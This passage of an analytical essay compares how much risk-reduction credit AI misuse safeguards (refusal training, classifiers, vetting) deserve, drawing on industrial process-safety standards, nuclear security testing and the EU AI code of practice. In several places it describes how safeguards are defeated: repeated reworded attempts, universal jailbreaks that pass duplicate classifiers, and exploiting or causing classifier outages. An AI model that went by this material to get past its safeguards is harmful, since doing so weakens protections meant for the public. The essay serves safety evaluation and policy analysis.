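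IEC 61511 also caps the credit engineers can claim for the basic process control system, the equipment that runs the plant day to day. According to Kenexis, an engineering consultancy, the cap is a risk reduction factor of 10, and engineers can count the control system at most twice per accident scenario. They also have to show that the protection layers are independent and assess common causes of failure. Higher claims need more proof, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-2* (2008), an Indian edition of the standard's older guidance, has a separate section of additional requirements for safety integrity level 4, the most demanding level.

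Applying these rules to the invented release requires some judgement. Refusal training resembles the control system, since the model that does the ordinary work also does the refusing. Its factor of 10 equals the cap. Classifiers are separate and resemble a dedicated safety system, so they might keep their factor of 20 if the developer had strong evidence for it. Vetting stops only 80% of attackers, less than the 90% in GE's checklist, so it would get no credit.

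| Rule | Refusal training lets through | Classifiers let through | Vetting lets through | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything | 10% | 5% | 20% | 1 in 100,000 |
| No credit for vetting | 10% | 5% | 100% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Also cap the classifiers at a factor of 10 | 10% | 10% | 100% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Treat refusal training and classifiers as one layer | 100% | 5% | 100% | 1 in 2,000 |
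| Treat them as one layer and cap it | 100% | 10% | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

The release still passes if the developer can show that refusal training and the classifiers are independent. If it can't, the remaining risk is ten times the permitted level under the strictest reading. The result therefore depends mostly on how independent two safeguards from the same company are.

Plant engineers have learned to distrust some backups that seem separate from the main system. *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*, an article by the safety consultancy exida, notes that backup controllers often sit in the same chassis and share the same backplane, the board that connects them. Kenexis reports that its engineer Ed Marszal does not count a controller on hot standby as redundancy. Similarly, running a second copy of a classifier on another server protects a developer against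 an outage, but the same jailbreak will get past both copies.

### How nuclear sites test for attackers

A process plant has to survive accidents, whereas a nuclear site also has to stop people who want to cause one. Security planners at such sites use a formula close to the one for AI misuse:

risk = probability of attack × (1 − system effectiveness) × consequence

System effectiveness is the chance that the guards, fences, sensors and other defences stop an attack before the attackers achieve their aim, so 1 − system effectiveness corresponds to 1 − credit. Pickrell, Abdelhaq and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Nuclear Security*, propose that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a minimum system effectiveness. Their work for Sandia National Laboratories adapts a US Department of Energy method, and plants could choose whether to use it.

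The method measures effectiveness against a design basis threat, an official description of the attackers a site must be able to defeat, including their number and likely characteristics. A developer that claims credit for a safeguard against "misuse" in general has no such description. It would have to specify the attackers, for example a team of three people with a €10,000 budget, 20 accounts and six months.

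In June 2025, a contractor to Sandia tried the method at the Monticello nuclear plant in Minnesota. It built a computer model of the site and simulated attacks up to 250 times each, stopping sooner if the results were precise enough. The software drew the outcome of every encounter at random, including whether a guard noticed an intruder and whether a shot hit. Analysts should check such simulations against live exercises in which mock attackers take on the guards, and correct the model where the results differ. The pilot left out the probability and consequences of an attack. Sandia hasn't released the plant's scores because they contain protected security information.

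The simulated attackers had to get through the whole system in sequence. Pickrell and colleagues call this the holistic method, and prefer it to calculating a probability for each layer and combining them. For sites without simulation, they multiply the chances that each sensor misses an intruder. Three sensors that each miss 10% of intruders would then detect 99.9% of them, assuming the misses are independent, as in the invented release. A developer following the holistic method would have testers attack the complete release, starting with an application for an account, and count the campaigns that succeeded.

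Pickrell and colleagues also reduce the measured success rate to allow for the limited number of tests:

system effectiveness = (wins ÷ tests) × (1 − 1 ÷ (2 × √tests))

If the defenders win all 250 runs, the score is 96.8%, not 100%. The same discount can apply to a safeguard test in which no campaign gets through. For comparison, the table also includes FAR.AI's rule of thumb for searches that find nothing.

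| Campaigns, none successful | Credit by the nuclear formula | Residual risk | Credit by the rule of thumb | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 96.8% | 1 in 3,200 | 98.8% | 1 in 8,300 |
| 2,500 | 99.0% | 1 in 10,000 | 99.88% | 1 in 83,000 |
| 25,000 | 99.7% | 1 in 32,000 | 99.99% | 1 in 830,000 |

For the invented release, 250 campaigns without a success would not be enough under either method. The nuclear formula requires 2,500 campaigns without a success. If the developer's original figure of 0.1% were correct, 2,500 campaigns would include two or three successes on average, and showing 99% would take about 3,100 campaigns.

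The nuclear formula can give a higher score for fewer tests. Below 33 tests, Pickrell and colleagues use (wins + 0.5) ÷ (tests + 1), which gives 97.6% for 20 wins out of 20, a higher score than for 250 out of 250. They then lower the score by multiplying it by a separate probability of detecting the attack. A developer that used the formula without this second step could get a higher score by stopping its tests early.

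Pickrell and colleagues warn the regulator against making the minimum score more cautious, since even a flawless site can reach only 96.8% with 250 runs. That concern is reasonable for guards and fences, but the hypothetical release needs 99%, so lowering the requirement to 96.8% would mean accepting more than three times the permitted risk.

Applied to AI, their proposal could also lead a developer to weaken its safeguards if they had been given too much credit. At present, a US plant may not make changes that reduce the effectiveness of its security plan, which discourages voluntary improvements because they become permanent. Under the proposal, a site could change its defences freely as long as its score stayed above the minimum. A developer with the same freedom might drop vetting because its risk estimate would rise only from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000. If attackers made 50 attempts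 each, the residual risk would then be about 1 in 1,100.

### Where the comparisons fail

In a plant accident, no one is looking for the valve that will fail, and the credit for equipment rests on failure rates that stay roughly the same from year to year. A classifier's failure rate, by contrast, depends on who is attacking it and what they have learned. GE's rule that a safeguard must be independent of the initiating event is almost impossible to satisfy for misuse, because the initiating event is a person's decision to attack, and the same person's skill determines whether the safeguard fails. Read literally, the rule would give no misuse safeguard any credit.

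The 90% rule also means something different when someone is attacking. A pressure sensor that is out of service one day in ten usually still catches a fault, because the fault's timing doesn't depend on the outage, but an attacker can wait for a classifier outage or cause one.

The nuclear rules come closer because they assume an intelligent opponent, but physical attacks are rare and the attackers risk their lives. Someone who fails to break into a power plant probably won't try again the next day, while someone whose prompt is blocked by a classifier can reword it and try again from home. A weakness in one plant's fence also helps only people who attack that plant, whereas one person's universal jailbreak can help many people at once. But a developer can retrain a classifier in a few hours, faster than a plant can rebuild a wall.

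Simulation is also harder to transfer to AI safeguards. The Monticello model used government data on the effects of weapons, and many other values, such as the speed at which people move, were standardised. There is no such data on how people invent jailbreaks. Automated attacks can supply thousands of campaigns, but Nasr and colleagues showed that they miss weaknesses people find. The automated results would therefore need correcting with live attempts, as the nuclear simulations were.

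Even in nuclear security, the probability of attack has been a problem since the 1970s. Attackers choose targets partly based on their defences, so the terms in the risk formula depend on each other, which isn't the case for the random failures that engineers usually study. Pickrell and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring only effectiveness. Like credit, effectiveness alone doesn't show whether the risk is under a threshold.

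The rules that transfer best don't rely on stable failure rates. A developer can exclude safeguards that nobody outside can check, let credit lapse after a change, and refuse to multiply the credit for two safeguards until a test has shown that they fail independently. The cap of 10 is harder to justify because it comes from experience with industrial control systems. A developer could still cap credit for safeguards that haven't had adversarial tests, but it would have to choose the number itself.

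### What the EU code of practice asks for

The European Union already has some rules about crediting safeguards for developers of the most advanced models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company can meet the AI Act's requirements on systemic risk, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. Its chapter on safety and security covers weapons and cyber attacks, among other dangers. The chapter calls safeguards "mitigations", and its examples include filters, refusal training and limiting access to vetted users.

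The code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that companies can use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta hasn't signed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose models and penalise them for breaking the Act. The chairs who led the drafting expected the safety chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

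When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they have to include a safety margin that allows for uncertainty about the model's capabilities, the accuracy of the assessment, and whether the mitigations will be "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". The changes to the invented release are examples of the first two, since an attacker who makes 50 attempts circumvents the classifiers and a setting that turns them off for some traffic deactivates them.

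The code doesn't specify the size of the margin. The invented developer could claim a tenfold margin by saying that its estimate is a tenth of the threshold, but the 50 attempts alone multiply the risk by 18, and the 2% gap alone by 21.

The mitigations must also be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for instance against jailbreaks, and the developer must test them in proportion to how much its decision depends on them. The invented release needs a great deal of testing because it is acceptable only with 99% credit, whereas a model that would be acceptable without safeguards needs little testing of them. Testing must cover whether each mitigation works as planned, whether people have got around it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change, which resembles management of change at a plant.

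The developer then sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margins are, and under what foreseeable conditions the explanation would no longer hold. For the invented release, with everything else unchanged, the explanation fails if attackers make 14 or more attempts each, if more than 0.9% of the risk is on routes without safeguards, or if a fifth of the classifiers' failures also defeat the other two safeguards. A developer that wrote down such limits would know what to monitor after release.

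The report must also compare the risk with mitigations in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full capabilities. These are close to the two figures needed to calculate credit. But Samwald and colleagues allow developers to express risk estimates in words such as "moderate", so a developer could give both estimates without revealing how much credit it gives its safeguards. The AI Office would then have to infer the credit from the ratings, as readers of Anthropic's Risk Reports do.

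The code is more specific about attackers who might steal a model than about those who might misuse it. For theft, companies must consider outside attackers including groups comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend, which is similar to a design basis threat. For misuse, evaluators must match the abilities of the people in the company's own risk scenarios, so a company that describes weaker attackers can give its safeguards more credit.

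Independent testers normally have to evaluate the model too, and some of them must have access to the version with the fewest safeguards after release. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the company must not know of any difference in safeguards that would materially increase the risk. GPT-6.2 Astra was missing refusals, but it could still have met this condition if nobody had tested it with the classifiers switched off.

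The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers test their mitigations separately and together, because mitigations that work well alone can have new weaknesses when combined. Some developers and outside researchers have started looking for structured ways to estimate residual risk from these tests. Until they find one, a signatory can choose its own method of combining its safeguards' estimated effects, including plain multiplication, as long as it can justify the result to the AI Office.
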